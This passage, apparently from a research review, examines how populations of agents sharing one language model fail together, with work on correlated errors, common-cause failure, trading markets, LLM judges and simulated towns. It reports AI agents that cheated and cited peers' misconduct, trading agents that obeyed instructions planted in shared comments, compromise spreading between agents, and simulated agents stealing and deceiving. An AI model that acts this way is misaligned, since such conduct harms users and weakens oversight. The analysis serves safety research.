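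That could mean there was little monoculture to begin with. But the estimates of difficulty come from the same models, so if every model in a sample misses a question, the formula treats the question as hard. Only a model that gets it right can expose the shared blind spot. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect in the populations that have the most of it. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the correlations among those models practically vanished, then reappeared as models from other developers joined the analysis. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so choosing a baseline requires an argument about what should count as independent.

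The objection is most damaging to raw correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have an error correlation of exactly 1, even if all they shared was a lack of knowledge. The link between accuracy and similar errors is also in doubt, because accurate models fail mostly on hard questions and, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, may tend to give wrong answers that are close to the right one.

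Comparisons between pairs on the same questions are more reliable, because the questions are equally hard for both pairs. Difficulty might account for much of the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found between different models, but it can hardly explain why copies of one model reached 0.68. It is also not a plausible reason for two models to give the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. On Hugging Face, Jo and colleagues themselves found two clusters of models that matched the models' origins, such as a common contributor or model family, rather than overall accuracy or subject. They concluded that some monoculture exists there, but could not tell whether it exists on HELM.

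*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a stricter baseline to test 38 models on ten sets of benchmark questions. For each pair of models, the other 36 were used to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general. Shared errors still exceeded the baseline on average. However, the baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so questions hard for all models could account for part of the excess.

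How much the baseline matters depends on the purpose of the simulation. If the goal is to learn whether a given set of agents will fail together, the raw rate of joint failure is the relevant measure, whatever the cause. The baseline matters when someone proposes replacing half of the agents with another model. The replacement would help if the failures came from a weakness that the other model doesn't share, but would achieve little if the task is hard for every model.

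### Sameness with and without incentives

Many simulations reward agents for matching one another or for differing, whereas leaderboard questions do neither. Agents that share a queue, for example, do better if they make their requests at different times. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes primary monoculture, the similarity that exists without incentives, from strategic monoculture, in which agents adjust how similar they are because they benefit from doing so.

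Sixteen models and 301 people answered questions that asked for simple things, such as a city, a color or a letter of the alphabet. The instruction was to give any valid answer, to match an unseen partner's answer, or to avoid matching it. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction, with no contact between runs. The table shows how often two answers were the same.

| Pair | Any valid answer | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
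|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

The models responded to incentives. They gave "1" 5.8% of the time when asked for any positive number, and 78.8% of the time when they had to match a partner. They were much better than people at matching but much worse at differing. When the goal was to differ, two copies of a model still gave the same answer about seven times as often as two people did.

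The models behind these averages differed widely. Copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer about 92% of the time under all three instructions, so they hardly responded to incentives. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 65% of the time without incentives and 11% when they had to differ. Models that reason at length before answering were generally better at differing, so newer models may have narrowed the gap with people since the experiment in November 2025.

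Ballestero and colleagues also tried to make the models differ more. Raising the temperature helped, as did telling a model to list many valid answers and pick one at random. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy changed their written reasoning but had little effect on their answers. Pairs that agreed more without incentives also tended to agree more when they were trying not to, but most models reduced their agreement considerably. A similarity test without incentives is therefore only a rough guide to how similar agents will be in a simulation where they gain by differing.

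### Why the number of developers is a poor measure

Models from different companies can make nearly identical errors, as Google's and Writer's do, so a population drawn from, say, five companies is not necessarily diverse. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points to one way such similarities can arise. Developers often train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which can pass on the larger model's exploitable weaknesses even if the two models come from different companies.

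*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents produced 48 versions of one program, using 23 models and three programming languages. Despite this apparent variety, many of the versions failed together.

In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues looked at the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and fair value did not explain. This part was more correlated between more capable models, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. Seven models form only 21 pairs, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect like the one Kim and colleagues found. But both studies suggest that a simulation with the best model from each of several companies may be less diverse than it looks.

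Tieman and Markou propose measuring diversity from what models write. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and used a compression program to find patterns shared by two models' answers, beyond similarities in how often each character appeared. Pairs with fewer common patterns had fewer shared errors on the separate benchmark questions. The excess of shared errors over the baseline, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers, which researchers measure more often, did not predict shared errors in this way.

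The most direct way to check for monoculture is to run each candidate model alone on the simulation's tasks and compare which tasks each model fails. Two models from the same developer that fail on different tasks add more diversity than two models from different developers that fail on the same tasks.

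## How a shared model makes failures coincide

When agents share a model, many of them may fail at once far more often than their individual failure rates suggest. Designers often add agents to a system in the hope that one agent's mistakes will offset another's. This is reasonable if the agents err independently, but extra agents that share a model may add little.

### How many independent agents a population is worth

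Suppose that each of N agents makes an error with variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean error) and that any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the total error is the sum of the N individual variances, plus ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents. Dividing the total by N to get the average divides the variance by N²:

Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ].

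Adding agents shrinks the term (1 − ρ)/N toward zero but leaves ρ unchanged, so the variance of the population's average stays above ρσ² no matter how many agents there are.

The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much. The average of n independent agents has variance σ²/n, and setting this equal to the expression above gives

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

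For 100 agents, the effective number is about 9 if ρ is 0.1 and about 2 if ρ is 0.5. Increasing the population to 1,000 raises these figures only to 9.9 and 2.0, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the formula to work on majority voting from 1989 and 1992.

Many copies of one language model can be equivalent to very few independent agents because their errors are correlated. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open models 529 questions requiring rough numerical estimates and measured each answer's error in powers of ten. The errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes thirty copies equivalent to 1.1 independent agents. The correlation between two different models was 0.591, at which thirty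 agents would be equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced a single agent's error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74–79% if the answers had been independent and unbiased on every question.

The copies shared the model's usual answer to each question, which was far too high on some questions and far too low on others. On any given question, the correlation between two copies' deviations from that answer was close to zero (between −0.010 and 0.032).

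If researchers repeat a single scenario many times and the agents do not interact, copies of a model will look independent, and a shared weakness will appear only as a high failure rate. The correlation appears when researchers compare scenarios that the model handles well with scenarios that it handles badly. For the same reason, as more copies vote, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct, rather than 100%, according to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*.

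Debate between the agents added conformity on top of monoculture without making the teams much more accurate. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, three rounds reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged.

### Why averages understate the danger

Many harms depend on how many agents fail together. Suppose that 100 agents each fail in 1% of situations, and that harm occurs only if at least 20 of them fail in the same situation. On average, one agent fails per situation whether or not the failures are related, but the probability of harm depends on whether they are.

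| Relation between failures | Average number of failures | Chance of at least 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 | About 2.5 in 10²⁰ |
| A tenth of each agent's failures have a shared cause | 1 | About 0.1% |
| All failures have one shared cause | 1 | 1% |

There are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ ways to choose which 20 of the 100 agents fail. If failures are independent, each has a probability of 0.01²⁰ × 0.99⁸⁰, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴¹. Multiplying these and adding the small probability of more than 20 failures gives a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ that at least 20 agents fail. If a single cause produces every failure, all 100 agents fail in 1% of situations and none fail in the rest.

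The middle row uses a method from reliability engineering, which deals with the same problem in redundant pumps and generators. Engineers call the failure of several components for one reason a common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analysts first identify groups of components with a high potential for such failures, usually because they are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The simplest model of such a group, the beta-factor model, splits each component's failure probability p into a shared part, βp, and an independent part, (1 − β)p. When the shared cause occurs, the whole group fails.

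If each of 100 agents fails in 1% of situations (p = 1%) and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause (β = 0.1), that cause makes all 100 agents fail together in 0.1% of situations. This accounts for almost all of the chance that at least 20 agents fail at once, even though nine-tenths of each agent's failures are independent, because independent failures at a rate of 0.9% per agent almost never coincide in such numbers.

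The usual summary statistics show little of the change. For outcomes that are either failure or success, the variance σ² in the formula is p(1 − p), as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. In the beta-factor example, a correlation of about 0.1 raises the standard deviation of the number of failures from 1.0 to 3.3, while the chance of 20 failures rises by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁶.

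Even the correlation does not determine how large the risk is. Suppose that situations vary smoothly in difficulty, following a beta distribution, instead of a single shared cause making every agent fail. Keep the average failure rate at 1% and the correlation at 0.1. The chance of at least 20 failures is then about 0.7%, seven times as high as with the shared cause. But if harm requires 50 failures, the chance is less than 0.01% with the smooth variation and still 0.1% with the shared cause. Estimating the risk of a mass failure therefore requires knowing the distribution of joint failures, which takes many more observations than an average correlation does.

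Financial regulators often measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst small fraction of cases. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply it to fleets of agents that share one underlying model. They prove that a shock common to all the agents keeps the expected shortfall above the average loss however large the fleet becomes, whereas independent losses average out. In a very large fleet with the failure rates of the beta-factor example, about 11% of the agents fail on average in the worst 1% of situations, compared with close to 1% if failures were independent.

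Even a slight correlation between agents' failures can make a voting system miss a strict reliability target. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes running the same task on many agents and taking a vote, splits the risk in much the same way. The system's failure probability is ρp plus (1 − ρ) times the probability under independence, where ρ is the correlation and p is one agent's error rate. For eleven agents with a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.99, this formula gives a failure probability of almost 5% (0.99 × 0.05), about the same as for a single agent, although the paper concludes that such a system would still be extremely reliable. Even a correlation of 0.001 would add 50 failures per million tasks, when the six-sigma standard allows 3.4.

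Small groups are also at risk when agents check one another's work. If three reviewers each miss 1% of errors independently, all three miss the same error about once in a million. If a tenth of each reviewer's misses come from a cause all three share, they all miss about one error in a thousand. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that organizations may take the reviewers' agreement in these cases as confirmation.

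The beta-factor model can also overestimate common-cause failure because it assumes that a shared cause disables the whole group, while a prompt that misleads one agent may not mislead every copy. The NRC acknowledges that uncertainties in its models can lead to such overestimates, and singles out two questions for revised guidance: which components belong in a group, and how to treat failures that span separate reactor units. For AI agents, the equivalent question would be whether two companies' fleets that run the same model with different prompts and tools belong in one group or two.

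### Correlation among trading models

The trading test by Ross and colleagues gives an idea of how high the floor on variance can be when the models differ. Seven models responded separately to 64 scenarios that varied recent price movements, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between an asset's price and its fair value. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per model and scenario. They call the part of a trade that the gap does not explain "non-corrective" because it does not simply push the price toward fair value.

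This part was more similar in pairs of more capable models. A regression on the pair's average capability and on whether the two models shared a developer explained 48% of the variation between pairs when capability was measured by Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's votes, and 58% when it was measured by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Perhaps capable models notice the same subtle features of a situation, or perhaps training toward answers that people prefer makes them alike. The experiment did not test either explanation.

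The non-corrective part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over an unlimited number of such models would still leave a variance of 0.010. The ratio of these variances gives a correlation of about 0.48 between models, so averaging any number of them would reduce the variance no more than averaging about two independent models.

Individual agents are probably less alike than that, because a deployed agent acts on a single answer, while averaging five answers removed much of each model's randomness. But the extra randomness would cancel out in a large population, so the floor would stay at 0.010. The floor is also not strictly an error floor, because a non-corrective trade may be a sensible reaction to volatility or news.

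The evidence for the link with capability is weak because the 21 pairs are far from independent: each model appears in six of them. Ross and colleagues checked their formula by repeatedly drawing groups of two to eight from the same seven models. This confirms the arithmetic but cannot show what a truly different model would contribute.

A higher correlation among better models does not necessarily make them riskier. The floor is the correlation multiplied by the variance, and more capable models may make smaller non-corrective trades, which would reduce the variance. If the correlation doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 while the variance fell from 0.03 to 0.01, the floor would drop from 0.009 to 0.006. Ross and colleagues recognize that the variance matters but do not report how it changes with capability.

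### When acting alike helps and when it harms

In the market runs, acting alike helped as long as the agents had sound information. Each market mixed agents running the same language model with noise traders, which buy and sell at random. The fair value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after another third. With all three models, the price followed fair value more closely as agents replaced noise traders.

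Once no noise traders were left, the average distance between price and fair value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The distance was smaller for models that traded more strongly on gaps between price and fair value. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, traded the most cautiously and had the largest distance.

The effect reversed when all the agents read the same misleading comments about the fair value. The price then strayed further from the fair value as the share of model-run agents grew, and without noise traders the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders. For example, when the fair value jumps to 120 and the price is still near 100, agents should buy. But an agent that believes the displayed value is 25–30% too high puts the true value at 92 to 96, so it sells. Because all the other agents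 have read the same comments, no independent group of traders corrects the price.

The comments also instructed the agents to trade on the lower estimate. The runs may therefore reflect obedience to a common instruction as much as a common error of judgment. The difference matters for a hazard simulation because a system that keeps outside text from acting as an instruction might prevent the obedience but not the error.

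Ross and colleagues ran five replicates of each condition in the markets without commentary and three in the markets with it. A few replicates are enough to detect an increase as large as five- to sevenfold if the runs vary little, but three are too few to find rare outcomes. They also varied the share of model-run agents but not the population size, so they did not test whether the floor persists as a market grows.

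### Separating the shared model from shared information

All three models went wrong after reading the comments, which suggests the comments were the cause rather than any one model's weaknesses. A market with several models would test this more directly.

In an appendix, Ross and colleagues show how to separate the two influences by dividing each agent's non-corrective action into three independent parts. One part, with variance σ_a², is common to agents on the same model. Another, with variance σ_p², is common to every agent because they all face the same conditions. The last, with variance σ_ξ², belongs to the individual agent. The correlations are then

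ρ_same = (σ_a² + σ_p²) / (σ_a² + σ_p² + σ_ξ²) for two agents on the same model, and

ρ_different = σ_p² / (σ_a² + σ_p² + σ_ξ²) for two agents on different models.

Subtracting the correlation between different models from the correlation within one model gives the part of the variance due to the shared model. Ross and colleagues do not report both correlations for their markets, but the numerical estimates in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study illustrate the calculation. The correlation there was 0.906 within a model and 0.591 between models, so about 32% of the variance would be due to the particular model, 59% to what all the models had in common, and the remaining 9% to the individual answer.

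On these figures, mixing models would help only a little. A very large population split equally among five models would have an average correlation of about 0.65 (0.591 + 0.315/5) and be equivalent to 1.5 independent agents, compared with 1.1 for a population using one model. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with single-model teams, and no combination beat the most accurate model.

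The division probably understates what training contributes. It attributes any similarity between two different models to their shared conditions, but models from different developers learn from much of the same text, which can give them common tendencies. In the seven-model test, more capable models were also more similar to each other, which is hard to explain by the scenarios alone.

Some of the common part may be an artifact of the simulation. Ross and colleagues trace most of it in their markets to identical starting portfolios, which make agents run out of cash or stock at about the same time. Real traders hold different portfolios, so a simulated crash that depends on identical ones could fail to occur in a real market. Giving the agents different starting portfolios would be an easy way to check.

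*Machine Spirits* (2026) provides part of the missing comparison by running 50-step asset markets with either one model or several. Except with Qwen3-32B, single-model markets formed price bubbles either in every run or in none. Mixed markets varied widely between runs of the same configuration. A bubble came with early volatility in 30% of runs, with late volatility in 12% and with volatility throughout in 10%, while another 18% of runs were volatile without a bubble. Bubbles sometimes formed even when bubble-prone models were in the minority.

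The underlying model thus had a large effect on the outcome of those markets. But mixing models made the result of any single run harder to predict, and did not simply dilute the danger. Running both kinds of market again with different news for each agent would also separate the effect of the model from the effect of the information.

### Sameness without contact

In some of Anthropic's experiments, agents made the same choice even though they shared little information beyond their instructions. In an early version of the game-building experiment, agents running the same model all came online at the same time, and 18 out of 30 named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". A branch can have almost any name, so independent choices would rarely match.

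Agents in a writing workshop were free to choose their own subjects, yet several of them, across several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic discusses this case under the heading of conformity, but it is especially clear evidence of monoculture, because agents in different runs could not have copied one another.

Another swarm of agents had instructions to work together and each create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that could compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures, so having a channel for warnings evidently did not ensure that they used it well.

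Similarity between agents did the most harm in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by defecting, whatever the others do, but all of them do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. The agents settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. In principle, their similarity could have led them all to cooperate instead. A shared model makes agents likely to act alike, but whether the outcome is good depends on the model's tendencies and the situation, as it did in the trading markets.

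Anthropic does not say how many times it ran most of these experiments, so they show that such coincidences happen but not how often. It expects deployed agents to be more varied, which would probably reduce trivial coincidences such as choosing the same branch name. That variety would help less if all the agents suddenly faced the same unfamiliar event and their separate histories were irrelevant to it.

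### When agents respond to one another

The prisoner's dilemma agents could communicate, so conformity may partly explain why they defected simultaneously. Nagaraj and Lee show how agents' responses to one another add to the effect of a shared model. In their simplest case, the harm each agent causes rises by a fraction λ of the average harm the other agents cause. This multiplies the population's average harm by 1/(1 − λ), so a common shock does twice as much harm when λ = 0.5 as it would if agents didn't respond to one another.

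If λ is constant and there is no common shock, this feedback raises the average harm but creates no extra risk of a disaster in a large population, because the independent errors cancel out before the feedback multiplies them. The result changes if agents defer to one another more under stress, so that λ rises from, say, 0.2 in calm conditions to 0.6 in a crisis. The multiplier then jumps from 1.25 to 2.5 for the whole population at once, even if every agent runs on a different model, so mixing models would not remove the correlation.

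Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that we don't know whether agents really defer more under stress. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models in a trading game followed their own private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for financial professionals. The models were less likely to follow the crowd, although some began to do so when their instructions emphasized profit.

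A failure can also spread from agent to agent, and a shared model can make this easier. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of contagion, whether an outbreak spreads widely depends on how many others each compromised agent compromises on average. If agents have four contacts on average and an attack succeeds on each contact with a probability of 0.4, that number is 1.6, and a large outbreak reaches about 64% of the population. If more varied models halved the attack's chance of success, the number would be 0.8 and the outbreak would die out.

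But an agent may also persuade others to join in without a technical exploit, and a persuasive message may work on many different models. If each compromised agent won over another 0.4 agents that way, each would recruit 1.2 in total, and a large outbreak could reach about 31% of the population. So diversity that protects against a technical attack might not prevent an outbreak that also spreads by persuasion.

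Monoculture and conformity also came together in a 2026 incident described in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026). During testing, OpenAI agents took part in serious misconduct and justified it by pointing to their peers' conduct. Agents with similar training and tasks may have been inclined to misbehave in the same way from the start, which would be monoculture. Those that carried on because others were doing so were conforming.

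The agents' stated reasons do not show how much each influence mattered. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the others' messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may have persuaded them, or only given them an excuse for what they would have done anyway. Nagaraj and Lee argue that researchers cannot distinguish a common cause from contagion or mutual influence using population totals alone, and recommend changing which agents can contact which others. Here, that would mean repeating the tests in a contained environment with the same agents and tasks but no way to exchange messages.

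## How a single-model population can hide a hazard

A population built on one model can also make a system look safer than it is. A failure may not occur in the chosen model, or may occur only when different kinds of agents interact. Failures may be concentrated in a few runs, so that the rest show none. If another language model reads the logs, it may miss the same things as the agents it judges.

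### When the chosen model lacks the failure

A single-model run can miss a hazard if only some models fail and if the real system will contain a model that the simulation left out. The first condition is easy to meet. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that, for four of eight models, populations reliably talked themselves into confident agreement on false claims. A researcher who simulated only one of the other four could easily have missed the problem.

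De Marzo and colleagues found a similar difference between models in their study of political opinions. The Gemma agents got stuck on "biological sex classification", but Llama 3.1 8B agents left that opinion from every starting split. Groups could get stuck on about 60% of opinion pairs with a Gemini model and 30% with GPT-5 mini.

A simulation with only Llama agents can hide Gemma's weaknesses, which can matter even to a company that deploys only Llama agents. They don't affect the company as long as it keeps the same model and its agents meet no others. But companies often replace their models, and an agent that trades or negotiates on the open internet will meet agents that its owner did not choose.

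### When the failure needs unlike agents

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,950 games in which six agents had to fill a common pool. Each agent started with 40 units and put in 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120 units, a catastrophe wiped out everyone's remaining units with a probability that the agents knew in advance. An equal share of that target was 20 units per agent, or 2 per round.

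Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents never missed the target. When Qwen3-235B took one of the six seats, the groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents almost always contributed exactly 2 units per round, which added up to the 120-unit target with no margin. Qwen tended to contribute 2 units per round until the last round, when it contributed nothing. When the group entered the final round needing 2 more units per agent, Qwen contributed nothing 92% of the time and Gemini 0.1%.

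The success rate of the Gemini-only groups did not reveal this fragility. Groups of Grok 4.20 agents also reached the target every time, but they contributed about 35 units each and could easily make up for a partner who stopped early.

Single-model runs also exaggerated the danger for one mixture of models. Groups of six Qwen agents reached the target in only 2% of games, but most groups of five Qwen agents and one Grok agent reached it.

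It is fair to object that nobody needed a mixed run to find any of this. Anyone who had run each model separately could have added up the average contributions:

- Five Gemini agents (20.0 each) and one Qwen agent (18.4) give 118.4, just short of the target.
- Five Claude Haiku 4.5 agents (20.9 each) and one Qwen agent give 122.9, and such groups did absorb the Qwen agent's shortfall.
- Five Qwen agents and one Grok agent (35.1) give 127.1.

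Single-model runs can be enough to reveal a hazard if researchers run every model and look at behavior as well as success rates. But adding up single-model averages predicts a mixed group's result only if agents behave the same way alongside other models. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 19.9 units among its own copies but 10.5 alongside five Grok agents, because it relied on their large contributions. The averages also cannot explain why 11 of the 30 games with one Qwen agent succeeded.

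Some harms arise when agents run on different models, so no single-model run can show them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel markets. Two markets ran entirely on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Opus agents closed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents and sold the same item for $3.64 more on average. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent in another market sold it to the same buyer for $38.

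The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair, they rated their deals 4.06 and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that users with less capable agents lost significant sums to stronger agents. An all-Opus market cannot produce this kind of loss, and a survey of users in a mixed market might not reveal it.

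### Stubborn minorities

Agents can also differ in that some never change their opinion. De Marzo and colleagues added such stubborn agents to a population of 50 ordinary Gemma agents and later removed them. With 35 stubborn supporters of "biological sex classification", the ordinary agents adopted that opinion and kept it after the removal. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced no lasting change.

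The new opinion lasted because each agent kept seeing a majority for it. A test that started from an even split would not have shown that the group could be tipped.

Thirty-five is a lot of agents to add to a group of 50, though De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10% were enough in some cases. Their formula shows what the number depends on. Let z be the number of stubborn agents divided by the number of ordinary ones, and let M be the balance of opinion in the whole population, from −1 to 1. The population settles where

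M = tanh[β(M + h)] + z(s − M).

As before, β is how strongly agents follow the majority and h is their own bias. The stubborn agents' opinion, s, is either 1 or −1. As z grows, the group's original majority eventually stops being a solution of the equation, and the ordinary agents switch to the opposite opinion.

If β = 2 and the agents have no bias, this happens when z is about 0.19, or ten stubborn agents for 50 ordinary ones. A bias of 0.1 against the stubborn agents raises the number needed to 15. The tipped opinion lasts after the stubborn agents are removed only if the bias against it is weaker than about 0.27. Fewer than 10% stubborn agents can tip a group against its own bias only if β is below about 1.5, unless random fluctuations help.

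De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach if it started evenly split. Their 100 pairs of opinions include cats versus dogs, so a misaligned group's opinion is not necessarily harmful. The experiments show that groups can be pushed away from their own leanings and stay there.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* found a different effect. Raising the share of stubborn agents to 10% hardly moved the average opinion (by at most 0.15) but often prevented agreement. The share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 100% to zero with a Llama model and to 83.3% with a small Gemma model. The two findings may be compatible, because 10% is well below the tipping point for a group with β = 2, and a minority too small to win over a population may still be able to prevent consensus.

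The tipping point also varies greatly between models. In naming games, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that a committed minority of 2% could overturn a convention among Llama 3 70B agents, while Llama 2 70B Chat agents needed 67% in one case. A tipping point measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to another's. Measuring a tipping point properly takes many runs. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) used 200 for each minority size and looked for the smallest minority that flipped the population at least half the time.

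Mixing models may offer little protection. De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models leaned the same way on most topics, so the models in a mixed population could share many weak points.

### When failures coincide in rare runs

Most runs may not show the failure even when the population is capable of it. Suppose that each of 100 agents fails in 1% of runs. If they fail independently, the chance that a run contains at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If one shared trigger causes every failure, all 100 agents fail together in 1% of runs, and the other 99% show no failures.

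If a shared trigger has a 1% chance of occurring in each run, 50 runs will produce no failures about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If each of the 100 agents in a run instead failed independently at the same rate, the chance of 50 clean runs would be about 1.5 in 10²². Fifty runs of 100 agents produce 5,000 agent histories, which can make a clean result look far more convincing than it is. With a shared trigger, these contain no more information about the failure than 50 histories would.

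The measured failure rate will also be wrong. Fifty runs have a 60% chance of producing no failures, a 31% chance of producing 100, and a smaller chance of producing 200 or more. The estimated failure rate per agent is therefore 0%, 2%, or at least 4%, while the true rate is 1%.

A mixture of shared and independent failures may be even more misleading. If a tenth of each agent's failures have a common cause, about 60% of runs contain at least one failure, but the failures are nearly always independent. A mass failure happens in only 0.1% of runs, so there is a 95% chance that none will occur in 50 runs. Researchers would see the failure regularly and might conclude that it never affects more than a few agents.

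All of this assumes that the trigger has only one chance to occur in each run, but a long run may include many. If a run contains 100 separate occasions, each with a 1% chance of the trigger, about 63% of runs will show the mass failure. Longer and more varied runs can therefore reveal a hazard that adding agents can't.

Researchers can also supply the trigger themselves, as Ross and colleagues did when they gave all their trading agents misleading comments. Running more replicates with generic comments would probably never have revealed the failure. But researchers can supply a trigger only if somebody has thought of it.

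*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to look for hidden hazards. It estimates how likely each query is to produce a harmful response, then extrapolates how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. The forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. For a single-model population, a researcher could test one agent in thousands of situations and find those in which every copy would probably fail. This would take much less compute than running all 100 agents, but it would miss failures that arise from interaction between agents.

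Mixing models makes a joint failure easier to detect but smaller. If 20 agents ran on each of five models, and each model had an independent trigger that occurred in 1% of runs, about 5% of runs would show a failure of 20 agents. The chance of seeing no failure in 50 runs would drop to 8%. Detection would improve less if the models shared triggers, as their shared errors on benchmarks suggest they might.

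### When the judge shares the blind spot

Lies, threats and bad advice are hard to count automatically, so researchers often have a language model read the logs and flag them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) explains that if GPT models systematically fail to recognize some error, a GPT-based judge may give high marks to GPT-written clinical text that contains it. In a single-model population, a judge from the same model family could overlook the same failure in every agent.

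*Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested whether a second model can correct the first. When questions contained a biasing appeal to authority, Qwen2.5-72B answered 66.5% correctly. A check by models from the same family raised this to 74.0%. A checker from another family did better on three of the four biases tested, but no family was best for every bias.

Judges may also favor text from their own model family, although this is hard to measure. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that a judge may prefer those answers because they are better, so a fair test has to control for quality.

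A judge from another company may not help either, because models from different companies share errors. However, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that juries of smaller judges from several companies can reduce bias. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against treating agreement between a judge and a related model as independent verification. Where possible, it is better to check agents' statements against records that no model wrote, such as account balances.

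### Five towns in Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared single-model and mixed populations over a much longer period. Ten agents lived for 15 days in a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. They needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if it ran out. They could steal credits or earn them by presenting their achievements to their peers, who voted on who deserved them. Proposals that won 70% approval could change the town's rules or remove an agent.

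Four of the towns each ran on a single model. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in all five.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | 4 |
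| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | 12 |

The crimes are punches, thefts and acts of arson that succeeded. Most of the totals come from *Emergence World*, the web page of the developer, Emergence AI. The page gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and neither source explains the difference.

A low crime count is not enough to show that a population is safe. The agents in the GPT-5-mini town hurt almost nobody, but they all died because they did not do what they needed to survive. In the Claude town, all the agents survived and they passed many laws, with 98% of 332 votes in favor. That level of agreement is not very reassuring either, since ten copies of one model are a weak check on one another's proposals.

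The towns show which models acted on encouragement to commit crimes, but the crime rates are weak evidence of how agents would behave without it. The prompt called violence criminal but listed punching and intimidating among the ways to gain influence, which agents needed. The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", and the conflict mediator's role explicitly included physical confrontations.

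Even so, the choice of model greatly affected the outcome. The Claude town had no crime in 15 days, while the Grok town collapsed within four. A researcher who ran only one of these towns would have reported a result that doesn't describe the mixed town.

### Did the mix change the agents?

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's behavior depends partly on the norms of the population around it, which they call normative drift. Their main evidence is the share of each model's actions that broke the rules.

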